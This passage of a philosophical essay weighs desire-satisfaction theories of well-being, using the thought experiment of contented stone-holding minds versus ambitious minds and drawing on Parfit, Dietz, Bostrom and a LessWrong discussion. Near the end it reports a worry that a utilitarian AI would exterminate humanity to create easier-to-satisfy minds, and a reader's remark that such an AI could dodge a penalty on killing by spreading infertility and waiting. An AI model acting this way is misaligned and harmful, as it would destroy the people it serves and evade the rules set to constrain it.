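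Suppose the craving has strength 10 each morning and the regret has strength 3. On a summative theory you gain 7 a day, or 2,555 a year, from something you would rather not have. Giving the regret a weight of 1.2 would reduce the daily gain only to 6.4. The weight would have to exceed about 3.3 to turn the gain into a loss, and a stronger craving would require a higher weight. Parfit thinks that having and satisfying these desires is in no way better for you, and he doesn't seem to think this depends on how strong the craving is. If he is right, no fixed weight will give the correct answer in every such case.

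He therefore considers a simpler rule, that a desire doesn't count if you would prefer not to have it. This rule excludes the craving, but Parfit rejects it because of its implications for pain. He holds that an experience is painful because you want it to stop. If you are in great pain, you have a very strong desire not to be in that state. You would also prefer not to have this desire, because if you didn't mind the state, it wouldn't be painful. Under this rule, then, your desire doesn't count, so your great pain can't be bad for you, which is absurd.

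We could use Frankfurt's distinction to repair the rule by ignoring only those desires that a person doesn't want to act on. The unwilling addict doesn't want his craving to move him to do anything, so we would ignore it. A person in pain would rather not have the desire for relief, but as long as he has it, he usually wants it to move him to call a doctor, so in most cases we would count it.

However, the repaired rule wouldn't always count pain as bad. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Presumably he wanted the torment to stop, but didn't want that desire to make him take the drugs. The rule would then imply that the torment was not bad for him. It is much more natural to say that the torment was very bad for him and that he thought clarity was worth it.

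Neither version of the rule affects the simple world. No stone-holder wishes it didn't want its stone, so its score of 10 still counts. A stricter rule could count only desires that their holder approves of. That would reduce the stone-holder's score to 0, but it would also ignore every baby's hunger, since babies have no opinion about being hungry.

### Parfit's global preferences

Parfit allows that some other revision might meet these objections, but he thinks it simpler to count only global preferences. In the drug case, these are your preference not to become an addict and your later preference to be cured. The morning cravings don't count because you already took them into account when you formed your preference about the addiction as a whole. Parfit thinks countless other cases are like this one, in that one course would satisfy more of a person's local desires, but he would globally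 prefer the other whichever he took.

This is a better reason to give certain preferences authority than their position in a hierarchy. You knew about the cravings when you decided against the addiction, so adding them in afterwards would count them twice. But this reason applies only to people who took everything into account. An ambitious mind that wants to be ambitious because it expects to achieve all ten of its goals hasn't considered that it will fail at four of them.

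Heathwood complains that Parfit never makes clear which preferences are global. Parfit recalls at the start of his book that he once hoped to become a philosopher. Few desires seem bigger, yet this one was about a career, not a whole life. The definition also includes preferences about a part of one's life considered as a whole. But an addict who wants his injection on Tuesday morning can consider that injection as a whole, and then his craving is global too. If Parfit meant that a preference is global unless a higher-order preference conflicts with it, he would face his own objection about pain.

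Parfit could answer that an addiction is a much larger part of a life than one injection, and that a preference about the larger part should prevail. Whether a preference is global would then be a matter of degree, as most readers probably understood already.

The vagueness affects how the two worlds compare. The ambitious mind's wish to have goals of its kind is presumably global, so the mind scores at least 5. Its goal of being a good parent may also be global, and if all ten goals are, its score returns to 9. A stone-holder that wants only to be holding its stone at the moment has no global preference, so nothing counts in its favour under the theory. But if it wants to spend its life holding a stone, that is a satisfied preference about a whole life, and its score returns to 10. To have such a preference, it would need to be able to think about its life as a whole, but it wouldn't need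 an opinion about any of its preferences. Parfit's theory could then also rank the simple world higher.

### Is the drug case possible?

Heathwood also doubts that anyone could be in the position Parfit describes. In Parfit's case, you strongly want the injection each morning, know when you are getting it, and still want it while it happens, yet feel no pleasure. This is hard to imagine, and it conflicts with Parfit's own account of pleasure, under which an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it.

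If the injection is pleasant, the case loses most of its force. Heathwood compares it to a friend introducing you to a healthy food that you come to crave and can have every day. He adds that psychologists define addiction by the distress or harm it causes, so the word leads readers to expect something bad that the case excludes. The regret remains, but it begins to look irrational, like the scruples of someone with a severe religious upbringing who disapproves of innocent pleasures he regularly has. It would be best for him to lose the scruples. If he can't, Heathwood thinks he should enjoy the pleasures even though this frustrates a weaker preference.

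Parfit's view has some support. In later work he preferred to explain pleasure and pain by liking and disliking rather than by desire, and on that account a person can want the injection without liking it. Heathwood himself thinks pleasure is connected to desire in only one sense of "desire", so the addict may desire the drug in another sense, feeling driven to take it but getting no pleasure from it.

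But a summative theorist can use the same distinction. He can say that satisfying a drive with no attraction in it is not good for anyone, and leave such drives out of the sum. The drug then does the addict no good, so the theorist reaches Parfit's verdict without appealing to second-order or global preferences.

So in the simple world, it matters how the stone-holders want their stones. If they merely feel driven to grip them, as someone might feel driven to check a lock, then perhaps the 10 should not count. If the stone attracts them and they enjoy holding it, they are like the person with the new food, and the drug case gives us no reason to lower their score.

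### Fifty excellent years

In his other argument for global preferences, Parfit compares fifty excellent years with an endless drab life. If an excellent year is worth 100 and a drab year is worth 1, the excellent life totals 5,000, and the drab life exceeds that total after 5,000 years. A global theory still ranks the excellent life higher, provided that Parfit would prefer it whichever life he led.

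Heathwood thinks the summative verdict is correct, at least for someone who lives the drab life without wishing for the other one, and he argues for it through a series of small changes. Almost everyone would choose a hundred years, each about 95% as good, over the fifty excellent years. The next life lasts two hundred years, each 95% as good again, and so on. Each life seems better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C, then the last life is better than the first. At these rates, a year's value falls from 100 to 1 in about ninety steps, by which point the life lasts about 6 × 10²⁸ years.

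Global preferences don't seem to block the step-by-step argument from the excellent life to the drab one. Parfit would presumably prefer the longer life at every step, so if he is consistent, he will prefer the drab life to the excellent one. If he still prefers the excellent life, his preferences are inconsistent. If the global theory counts them as they are, it implies that each life is better than the other. If it corrects them first, his preference for the excellent life will probably disappear.

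Parfit could deny that "better than" is transitive, as Heathwood notes Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels do, though Heathwood finds transitivity undeniable. Parfit could also hold that at some step the life loses its last great love or achievement, and that no number of extra years makes up for this, but then the loss of those things, not the preference, would explain why the life is worse. Heathwood suspects that the intuition against the drab life comes partly from a bias towards the near future, and he mentions the view that we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers. That doubt also applies to his own chain, since most of its steps compare lives longer than the present age of the universe. Still, it is hard to see how doubling the length of a life while making each year only slightly worse could make it worse overall.

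No similar chain leads from an ambitious mind to a stone-holder, at least on the figures in the example. If the mind gives up its four failing goals one at a time, its score for its goals rises from 4 to 6, 8, 10 and then 12. It then has six goals, all satisfied, and exchanging them all for a stone would lower that score by 2.

### Wanting to be badly off

Preferences about one's own life can also make a preference theory contradict itself. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, imagines someone whose ordinary desires, for a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, mostly go unsatisfied and contribute −6 to his well-being. He also has a desire of strength 10 to be badly off, meaning to have a well-being below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his well-being is −6 + 10 = 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, his well-being is −6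 − 10 = −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

One response is that nobody can have such a desire. On one account of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and there is no consistent description of what this man would be trying to bring about. Skow thinks this response has awkward consequences. Suppose the man's only other desire is to eat peanuts, which he wants with strength 20, and he is eating them. His well-being is 10, his wish to be badly off is frustrated, and there is no contradiction. As he eats, he wants the peanuts less. When that desire falls below strength 10, he suddenly has to stop wanting to be badly off, although as far as he can tell only his appetite has changed. A contradiction also arises if A's only desire is that B be well off and B's only desire is that A be badly off, but it is very hard to believe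 that two people couldn't have those desires.

Skow prefers to let desires be satisfied to a degree, from 1 for complete satisfaction to −1 for complete frustration. The man's wish to be badly off is more satisfied the worse his life is going. Suppose that well-being can range from −20 to 20 and that the degree of satisfaction changes evenly across that range. If the man's well-being is −4, his wish is satisfied to degree 0.2 and adds 2 to the −6 from his other desires. The total is −4, which matches the well-being we started with. Even if the rate of change is uneven, the figures will match at some level of well-being as long as the degree of satisfaction changes without jumps.

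The ambitious mind's wish to have goals of its kind doesn't lead to this paradox, because whether it has those goals doesn't depend on its score. But suppose it instead wants, with strength 5, not to be as well off as a stone-holder, because it regards that much contentment as degrading. If this wish counts at its ordinary weight, the mind scores 9, which is below 10, so the wish is satisfied and there is no contradiction. The contradiction appears at a weight of 1.2, the same weight at which the ambitious mind would have caught up with the stone-holder. Satisfying the wish then brings the mind up to 10, which frustrates the wish, and frustrating it brings the mind down to −2, which satisfies it again.

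Skow's degrees of satisfaction remove the contradiction, but they don't help this mind score higher than the stone-holder. If the mind scored 10 or more, its wish would not be satisfied at all, and its goals alone give it only 4. So it will score less than 10 however much weight the wish gets. With a weight of 2, for example, the score might settle at 7, with the wish satisfied to degree 0.3.

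## The view that only existing preferences count

A critic of the simple world can also dispute which preferences belong in the sum, without changing the weights. Nobody wanted to hold a smooth stone until someone made a mind that did. If satisfying preferences matters because it gives minds what they already want, then creating a new preference in order to satisfy it achieves nothing, and the stone-holder's 10 points should not be in the table.

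### Rawls's complaint and Barry's reply

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that a theory built on satisfaction would treat people's attachments as disposable. Rawls (1982), in *Social unity and primary goods*, describes a society whose members all rank lives by how satisfied the person living each life would be. He writes a person's well-being as *u*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is circumstances such as income and rights, and *y* is features of the person, including abilities, character and final ends. Everyone tries to maximize *u*, and changing *y* is as good a way to do it as changing *x*. A man who can't afford to sail could save up for a boat or train himself to prefer walking.

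Rawls calls these people "bare persons", who are ready to "abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever doing so promises more satisfaction overall. A bare person who was a novelist would accept an offer to be turned into a stone-holder, because the stone-holder scores 10 and the novelist scores only 9 when the wish to be ambitious counts at its ordinary strength. Rawls objects that such a person has no way of life that is distinctively his own.

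A bare person has a preference about his preferences, which Rawls calls a highest-order preference. He wants whichever preferences will leave him most satisfied. He would therefore want to become a stone-holder, so a critic of the simple world can't object just by saying that second-order preferences matter. Unlike bare persons, the ambitious minds want to keep goals of a particular kind.

Rawls assumed that, on a desire-based theory, it is good for someone to have as many satisfied desires as possible. The political theorist Brian Barry replied that the more plausible view is that it is good for people to get what they actually want. He adapted a slogan about population from Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Barry was in favour of making desires satisfied but neutral about making satisfied desires.

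Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, mentions a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. He finds himself in the body of a rock star whose soul the Devil has just repossessed, while somebody else takes over his house and his wife. The songwriter complains that this isn't what he bargained for, and Barry agrees, since the man wanted everything to stay the same except that his songs would be hits. The case shows that wanting to succeed is different from wanting to swap one's life for a more successful one, though it isn't a case of conversion, because the songwriter still has his old desires.

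Goodin (1991), in *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, adds that wants belong to people and have no moral claims of their own, so a preference utilitarian should care about how those people's lives go. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether someone's life goes better when she acquires a new want and satisfies it.

### New desires as benefits

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls the two answers the proactive and reactive views. On the proactive view, acquiring a new satisfied desire directly benefits a person. On the reactive view, she benefits only when she gets something she already wants, in some sense of "already". Heathwood's summative rule is proactive, because it counts satisfied desires wherever they came from.

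Dietz gives three main reasons for the proactive view. First, introducing a friend to a hobby she comes to love seems good for her, and someone who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something, even if she has everything she cares about. Second, giving someone a desire that will be frustrated seems to harm her, which gives some reason to think that giving her one that will be satisfied benefits her. Third, the view explains why death is bad for people who have no plans, such as newborn babies, who have no desires about their long-term future. A heartbroken lover may also want nothing from the next forty years, but he would probably lose a great deal by dying tonight.

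*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) gives an example against the proactive view. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. The proactive view implies that we have done her a favour, which is hard to believe. It implies the same when someone gives Parfit's addict a craving and a drug to satisfy it.

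The example may be persuasive partly because it uses a tree, which Kate might never see. If the pill made her love a record she already owned, and she played it every evening, the pill would look much more like a favour. But then she would also get pleasure, which she presumably wanted before she took the pill.

Dietz also gives more general reasons for the reactive view. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. A man who wrongly believes there is a piano in his hall doesn't become a better judge of what is there by buying one. Changing someone's desires to match what she already has may be a similar kind of cheating.

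The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that what is good for a person must suit her. After hypnosis or religious indoctrination, a woman may care about new things, but Rosati would say she "has been made to fit them". People often hold desire theories because they think that nothing alien to a person can be good for her and that she should have a say in what her good is. Both ideas seem to count against other people changing her desires.

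Dietz also thinks the proactive view gives up part of what makes desire theories attractive. It treats satisfaction as hedonists treat pleasure, as good for you to accumulate whether or not you want it. On the reactive view, you should just get what you want, which fits Hume's idea that reason serves our desires and does not determine which ones we should have.

Rosati's reason and the thoughts about alienation apply to a novelist who is about to become a stone-holder, but they don't obviously apply to a mind that has wanted a stone from its first moment, because there was no earlier person who could find the desire alien.

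### The hypnotist and the bystander

Although it is easy to summarize, the reactive view is difficult to turn into a theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. Dietz thinks it hard to deny that she is better off with the book now that she wants it, even if the hypnosis did her no good. He uses the name Post-Acquisition Benefit for the general principle that getting something benefits a person who has already acquired a desire for it.

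Suppose a bystander knows about the hypnosis in advance and can't prevent it, but he can order the book today so that it arrives just after she begins to want it. Surely he benefits her too by ordering it, although she doesn't want the book yet. Dietz calls this principle Bystander Benefit.

People who like the reactive view should find both principles plausible, since neither the woman nor the bystander creates a desire in order to satisfy it. But if getting the book raises her well-being, the desire must count, and then the hypnotist who gave her both the desire and the book seems to have raised her well-being too, which the reactive view denies.

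One solution is to ignore desires that have the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or an infomercial. But then the woman's desire for the book doesn't count, so she gains nothing by getting it, which contradicts the first principle. Under this rule, it is also good to create satisfied desires without limit, as long as they have respectable causes. For example, a patient teacher could presumably bring up a child to want nothing but a stone.

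Another proposal, actualism, counts only the desires that people actually have, and uses them to judge what would have happened otherwise. If the hypnotist does nothing, the woman has missed no benefit, because her desire for the book is merely possible. If he does hypnotise her and buys her the book, she benefits from the book but not from the hypnosis, because judged by her actual desires, she would have been just as well off with the book and no desire for it. But this implies that he would have benefited her by giving her the book without hypnosis, even though she wouldn't have wanted it. Eden Lin points out that someone could even count as well off in a world where every desire he had there was frustrated. In the case of conversion, actualism works like the Actual-World method described earlier and favours whichever life the novelist ends up with.

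If we instead count only present desires, a young man who cares nothing for his old age gains nothing by saving for it, and the bystander does the woman no good by ordering the book early. The theory also implies that the same life can be good when we judge it on Monday and bad when we judge it on Tuesday, even though all that has changed is which desires lie in the future.

Idealizing the desires, by asking what a person would want after careful reflection, doesn't help. If we ask only her present self, we still ignore her future desires. If we also ask her future selves, the converted self may approve of her new desire however long she reflects.

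Dietz's best attempt is Choice-relative Desire Satisfactionism, on which a person's level of well-being is relative to a judge and a time. Satisfying a desire benefits the person, relative to that judge and time, only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what the judge does then. The hypnotist should ignore the desire for the book while he is deciding whether to create that desire. The bystander should count it, and so should the hypnotist once he has created it.

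This satisfies both principles, but Dietz thinks it has a serious drawback. It makes how well someone's life goes depend on who is judging it, which is strange. You may have more influence than I do over what a friend of ours comes to want, so her life could be going well when I judge it and badly when you do. The hypnotist can also look back on the hypnosis as having made the woman better off, even though he was right not to count it as a benefit beforehand.

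The result is even odder when the person can't prevent the change. Suppose a surgeon is about to turn a novelist into a stone-holder against her will. The surgeon has to ignore her future desire for the stone, because whether she has it depends on what he does. But the novelist can't control whether she will have it, so from her perspective it counts, and if the gains are large enough, she should regard the operation as good for her. The surgeon would then have to respect an objection that the novelist herself ought to drop, which is roughly the opposite of what people who care about autonomy wanted from the theory.

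### Reasons without benefits

Dale Dorsey uses the reactive idea in a theory of what people have reason to do. On his account, you have a self-interested reason to do something only if it promotes what you desire independently of doing it. He imagines an athlete who can pursue his Olympic dreams with mixed success or take a pill that will make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily manage. Dorsey grants that the pill would give the athlete more well-being, but thinks the athlete has self-interested reason to refuse it.

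This avoids the relativity, since it isn't odd for the hypnotist to have no reason to create a desire but to have a reason to satisfy it once he has created it. Dietz objects that the case doesn't support both of Dorsey's claims. Dorsey says settling for shuffleboard would be a terrible tragedy for him. But anyone who thinks so surely thinks the pill would make Dorsey worse off, which Dorsey denies.

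Dietz's objection seems right if the athlete's reason to refuse is supposed to be purely self-interested. But the athlete may have other reasons to refuse, as Heathwood suggested about the Brand-New Life. Dietz allows that people may have reasons to be true to themselves and to respect one another's autonomy. He adds that these reasons compete with well-being, so a large enough gain in well-being would outweigh them.

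### Antifrustrationism

Fehige's own solution is to stop counting satisfaction as a good. *Antifrustrationism*, a page on his view from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes him as writing that "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On this view, a satisfied preference is as good as no preference, and a frustrated one is worse than either. This is the same as Singer's ledger, and it satisfies both of Dietz's principles. The hypnotist creates a debit by making the woman want the book, and whoever gets her the book cancels it.

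One argument for the view is that outcomes should be ranked only by the complaints people would have about them. Someone whose preference is frustrated can complain, because she would prefer an outcome in which it was satisfied. Nobody has a complaint if the preference is satisfied or never existed, so those two cases rank equally. But this works only if complaints are all that matter. Someone with a satisfied preference may have something to be glad about, and a supporter of the proactive view will want to count that.

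The two worlds score as they did on the ledger, 0 for each stone-holder and −8 for each ambitious mind. The ambitious mind's satisfied wish to be ambitious adds zero whatever its weight, whereas in the last section a large enough weight put the ambitious mind ahead.

A planet with no minds also scores 0, the same as the simple world and 8 million a year more than the ambitious one.

| World of a million minds | Summative rule, *w* = 1 | Antifrustrationism |
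|---|---|---|
| Simple | +10 million | 0 |
| Ambitious, six goals in ten met | +9 million | −8 million |
| Ambitious, every goal met | +25 million | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |

An ambitious mind that achieved nine of its goals and missed the last would score −2, so it would have been better for that mind never to have existed. Fehige accepts such conclusions, but Dietz expects many people won't. He also points out that the original reasons for the reactive view, such as respect for autonomy, did not seem especially pessimistic.

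Dietz's other objection is that antifrustrationism isn't reactive. Its aim is to avoid frustration, and it doesn't matter which desires we avoid frustrating or how. If a woman wants to finish a novel and can't, removing her wish would deal with the frustration just as well as finishing the novel would, apart from any frustration the removal itself causes. So the view wouldn't satisfy someone who adopted it to protect the novelist's attachments.

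### Replacing attachments

A less pessimistic approach starts from person-affecting views in population ethics, which Narveson's slogan sums up. A preference-affecting view applies the same idea to single preferences, as Barry's version of the slogan does. If killing someone is bad for her, creating somebody happier doesn't make up for it. Likewise, if a woman loves her son, giving her a stronger and better satisfied love of stones doesn't make up for destroying her love for him.

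Suppose the pill that would change her falls into her coffee by accident, and you could knock the cup over. A rule against tampering with people without their consent gives you no reason to do so, since nobody is tampering. If you should still knock it over for her sake, the change must be bad for her in some way, even if she would be perfectly content afterwards, and lack of consent can't be the only objection to changing her.

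She will be glad of the pill once she has taken it, but only because it has changed her. If you knock the cup over, you treat her as she wants to be treated, both now and later. Letting her drink would mean ignoring what she wants now in order to please someone with different wants, who needn't have existed.

Versions of this approach differ over which preferences count. Counting only the ones people have now raises the problem of the young man who doesn't save for his old age again. It is better to count the preferences that will exist whatever we choose. The young man will want money at seventy whether or not he saves now, so that desire counts. The hypnotised woman's desire counts for the bystander, who can't affect whether she has it, but not for the hypnotist while he is deciding. This resembles Dietz's choice-relative theory, but we can use it as a rule for choosing without saying that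 anyone's well-being depends on who is judging it.

In the novelist's case, only the preferences she has at the time of the choice exist whichever option we choose. Her later ambitions exist only if we leave her alone, and the desire for the stone exists only if we convert her. Suppose her present preferences count for one year, and conversion would frustrate all ten of her goals and her wish to be ambitious. Conversion then scores −25 and leaving her alone scores +9, even if conversion would give her fifty contented years with the stone.

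This view protects attachments, but it may protect them too much. It implies that teaching a bored teenager to love music is good for her only if it helps satisfy a preference she already has, such as her wish not to be bored. It also gives the heartbroken lover little reason to stay alive for the sake of what he might come to want later.

A mixed view could count new preferences at a discount. If the desire for the stone counts for half its strength, it adds 5 a year to the novelist's life instead of 10, so her life without it, at 9 a year, is better. But a desire of strength 20 would count for 10, so a strong enough new desire could still outweigh her existing attachments.

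### The weight of a lapsed wish

If new preferences count fully, the case against conversion has to rest on the old ones. Let *w* be 1, so each year of ambitious life is worth 9. The novelist's wish to stay ambitious has strength 5, and it lapses when she becomes a stone-holder. If a lapsed wish counts for nothing, conversion is better from the start, because after *n* years it is worth 10*n* and ambitious life is worth 9*n*.

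If the wish counts once, as a preference frustrated in the year it lapses, conversion gives 10*n* − 5. If it counts in every year she spends as a stone-holder, conversion gives 10*n* − 5*n*, or 5*n*.

| Years | Not converted | Converted, wish counts once | Converted, wish counts every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 25 |
| 10 | 90 | 95 | 50 |
| 50 | 450 | 495 | 250 |

If the wish counts once, conversion draws level after five years and then stays ahead. If the wish counts every year, conversion always comes out worse. Adding the ten lapsed goals, which have a total strength of 20, delays the first result. If conversion frustrates all of them and they count once, conversion gives 10*n* − 25, draws level after twenty-five years and then stays ahead.

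The answer depends heavily on how much a preference matters after nobody holds it. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, note that some people think we can ignore past preferences, including those their holders have revised. Bostrom, in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, argues that past preferences count, and that a preference's weight is proportional to how long someone holds it, other things being equal.

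In Bostrom's main example, Alice and Bob come into existence, live for two hours and die. Alice wants a certain wall to be yellow throughout her life. Bob wants it to be blue for the first hour and green for the second. You will paint the wall long after they are dead, and you care only about satisfying their desires. Bostrom thinks you should choose yellow. If every desire counted equally, however long it lasted, the three colours would tie, and Bob would have twice as many desires counted as Alice just because he changed his mind. Bostrom instead divides each life into one-minute moments and gives each moment's desire the same weight, so yellow gets 120 and blue and green get 60 each.

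He also rejects the view that only a person's present and future desires have moral weight. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether a distant event has happened yet. If desires lost their weight once they were in the past, someone could escape an obligation by traveling in a fast enough spaceship. This is an unusual defense of Bob's wish for a blue wall, but it does challenge the view that the novelist's wish stops mattering at the moment of conversion.

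On Bostrom's rule, the weight of the wish depends on her life before the operation. Suppose that for the previous twenty years she has also wanted, with strength 5, never to become a stone-holder. Those years add 100 if we leave her alone and subtract 100 if we convert her. With another 5 subtracted in the year of the operation, converting her would take 205 years to match leaving her alone, and she would probably be dead by then.

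But the rule doesn't support counting the wish again in every later year. Bostrom imagines someone who wants to be king and sleeps dreamlessly for many thousands of years. It would be absurd if he woke with a claim to the throne that outweighed everyone else's wishes, because nothing had happened to strengthen it. The novelist's wish doesn't even lie dormant, since nobody holds it after the operation. One could answer that she wanted to be ambitious in each future year, so each year of stone-holding frustrates something different. But if her wish covered fifty years, its strength presumably already reflected that.

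A desire may also gain no weight from the time its owner spends thinking about other things. Bostrom leans towards counting only desires that a person is conscious of, because it seems arbitrary for an unnoticed desire to gain weight while its owner dreams about chess but not while she sleeps without dreaming. Few novelists spend much time consciously wanting not to hold stones. If the novelist has spent a total of one week in twenty years consciously wanting this, the 100 falls to about 0.1. The stone-holder's desire would also count only while it was thinking about its stone, but it thinks about little else.

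Bostrom's rule has awkward results for ordinary changes of mind. In his example, a sailor named Simbad always wanted a burial at sea but decided in the last week of his life that he would rather lie beside his wife. Most people would bury him beside her. Bostrom offers several explanations for this that don't give the last wish extra weight just for being last. Simbad may have understood himself better by then, or he may always have wanted a fitting end and been mistaken about what it was. If none of these explanations applies, Bostrom thinks burial at sea is the plausible recommendation for someone who cares only about maximizing satisfied desire.

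These explanations mostly don't apply to the stone-holder. The operation taught her nothing about herself, and she had no deeper wish that a stone turned out to satisfy. So there is a reasonable case for respecting Simbad's change of mind while still counting the novelist's old wishes heavily. But on Bostrom's rule, a long enough life with a stone would still outweigh those wishes, so this case doesn't prove that conversion is worse.

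Antifrustrationism gives her only limited protection from conversion. If we leave her alone, her ambitious life scores −8 a year, or −8*n* after *n* years. If we convert her and count her wish to be ambitious once, the total is −5, which is better within a year. If we count that wish every year, the total is −5*n*, which is still better than −8*n*. Conversion remains worse than leaving her alone only if we count more of her lapsed preferences every year. Counting all ten goals as well as the wish gives −25*n*.

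### Minds that nobody converted

None of this ranks simple minds lower if someone creates them from nothing, because they have no former wishes to count and no existing attachments to replace. If the only preferences that matter are those that exist whatever we choose, the preferences of both worlds' inhabitants don't count, and their scores give no reason to prefer either world.

Some person-affecting views do compare possible people. Narrow views permit us to create a worse-off person instead of a different, better-off one. Wide views require us to choose the better-off person if we are going to create one of them, which fits what most people think about Parfit's case of a woman who could have a better-off child by waiting three months to conceive. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that every version has problems, the narrow ones in an extended case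 of this kind and the wide ones in another where the choices are made one after the other.

Even if he is wrong, neither version favors the ambitious world. On the narrow view, we may create either population. On the wide view, applied to the summative scores with *w* at 1, we should create the stone-holders, who have 10 each instead of 9. If we count the frustration of new preferences but not their satisfaction, the stone-holders score 8 higher.

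Under Dietz's choice-relative theory, the maker of the new minds has to ignore all their desires, so the worlds tie at 0 for him. But a bystander who can't affect the choice counts those desires and should hope for the simple world. Neither has a reason to hope for the ambitious world unless he happens to want it himself.

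## The view that present people's wishes about future minds decide

Most people alive today would probably prefer ambitious minds to stone-holders as their successors. One could hold that the simple world is worse just because the people choosing don't want simple minds to exist. Someone who holds this view needn't find anything wrong with a stone-holder's life, but must explain why the choosers' wishes should decide the matter.

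### From one life to a population

The view comes up on LessWrong, a site for essays on reasoning and AI, in a discussion of Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012). Kaufman imagines that most people save up for fifteen years and have their brains wired for pleasure at thirty, and that the government then wires the few who refuse. If only happiness matters, the government may be doing the right thing. Kaufman finds this repellent and wonders whether preferences matter instead. But once wired, the people who refused would probably want to stay wired, so counting their future preferences could also justify forcing them. Counting only present preferences isn't much better, because it would ignore the later suffering that a mother's drinking can cause a fetus too young to want anything.

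One commenter replied that a preference-based theory leads to another kind of wireheading, in which someone changes people so that they want whatever is already true. A second commenter answered that most people would strongly object to such a change. He acknowledged that someone could instead leave existing people alone and create new people who want what is already true, which he thought would be horrible too.

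To solve this, he extended Parfit's global preferences, which he took to be preferences about one's own desires, from one life to whole populations. Giving someone a craving she doesn't want is bad for her, even if she can always satisfy it. Similarly, he argued, we have "global moral rules" about how many minds to create and of what kind, and creating minds whose wants break these rules is bad however satisfied they are. The commenter held that wireheading a person and also making her glad of it would not get around the rules, because creating a mind with those preferences breaks them too.

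The first commenter objected that enough satisfaction should make up for the breach. If giving someone a craving does *x* units of harm and each dose does *y* units of good, the good outweighs the harm after *x*/*y* doses. In the running example, if creating a stone-holder counts as −100, its satisfaction makes up for that in ten years.

The second commenter replied that Parfit's addict already has a lifetime's supply of the drug and is still no better off. He proposed using Singer's ledger only for preferences that break a rule. Satisfying an unwelcome preference would then only cancel a debit, while satisfying a welcome one would do positive good. Under his proposal, a stone-holder scores 0 at best, and the ambitious mind still scores +9 when its wish to be ambitious is counted at ordinary strength. The ambitious world therefore scores higher, which it didn't when the ledger applied to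 everyone.

The rule also explains why it would be wrong to create a stone-holder and then take away its stone, since its score would fall from 0 to −10. The commenter illustrates this with torture, an example he credits to Parfit. Nobody wants to acquire the desire for torture to stop, but once a victim has that desire, satisfying it is plainly good. However, the rule gives no independent reason to think that a stone-holder's satisfaction is worth nothing. Someone who thinks it is worth 10 can still ask why other people's disapproval should reduce it to 0.

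The objector then asked about a drug that makes someone desire as many paperclips as possible. That desire has no upper limit, so one could keep satisfying it forever. The second commenter said no amount of satisfaction could make it good to create such a desire, but admitted he didn't know how to measure how bad creating it would be. Without such a measure, the rules can't help much when every option breaks one of them.

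The other objection was that nobody had any global preferences before there was life, so the first creatures' wants can't have agreed with any. If wants matter only when they agree with such preferences, it seems none have ever mattered. He answered that a want is bad to create only if it breaks a rule, and since no rules existed yet, the first reasoning creatures got a "free pass". This is consistent, but it gives a lot of power to whoever comes first. If the first minds on a planet were stone-holders who disapproved of ambition, the wants of later novelists would break the rules.

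### Which creatures to create

In a follow-up post, *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, he says the question is urgent because he expects that an AI programmed with conventional utilitarianism would exterminate humanity and replace it with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy or who are easier to make happy. This is the replaceability argument applied to an agent that might be able to act on it. One reader suggested adding a penalty for killing, then pointed out that the AI could get around it by spreading infertility and waiting. A rule about which minds to create avoids this loophole because it counts against the replacement however the AI brings it about.

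The post proposes that a population with less total welfare can be better than one with more if its members have the complex values that humans have. On this view, for example, creating humans with a total welfare of 50 is better than creating animals with a total of 100. The post's author considered giving complex minds more weight, but disliked the implication that we could inflict large harms on animals for small gains to humans. He thinks the welfare of simple creatures counts once they exist, and he would rather not create them partly because looking after them would take resources from others. He makes exceptions for creatures that benefit complex minds enough, such as pets, and for cases where complex minds are about to die out and the only alternative to simple minds is no minds at all.

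The rule requires the complex population to have positive welfare. An ambitious mind that meets only four of its ten goals scores +1 if its wish to be ambitious counts, so a million such minds would rank above a million stone-holders with 10 each. If each met only three goals, it would score −3, and the rule would no longer rank them higher. It is odd that one more failed goal per mind should matter so much when a nine-point gap in welfare didn't matter at all.

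He found a different problem himself. Suppose that some animals in pain, with a total welfare of −75, will exist too. He thinks it would be bad to create the humans along with them, since the total would be −25, but it might be good to create the happy animals instead, since the total would be +25. So creating the humans is better than creating the happy animals if nobody else exists, but worse if the suffering animals exist, even if neither group can help them.

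His first solution was to stipulate that a population with negative total welfare is never better than one with positive welfare. But then the humans might have a duty to breed happy animals until the total rose above zero, which wouldn't help the animals in pain. He later decided that he had confused two cases. He was willing not to create some happy humans, but not to harm existing humans to create extra happy animals. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the suffering animals should affect whether it is better to create happy humans or happy animals. A reader similarly objected that happy animals in a distant supercluster could determine whether it was right to create a human here.

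The same reader thought it seemed wrong to refuse to trade one happy human for a trillion happy mice. Someone who prefers a million ambitious minds to a million stone-holders might well hesitate to choose one ambitious mind over a trillion stone-holders.

### What it is to value a kind of mind

Appealing to "our" rules raises the question of what makes a rule ours and why it should have any authority. The philosopher David Lewis's theory of value could answer this. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict can want his next dose without valuing it, because he would rather not want it. Lewis then says, roughly, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

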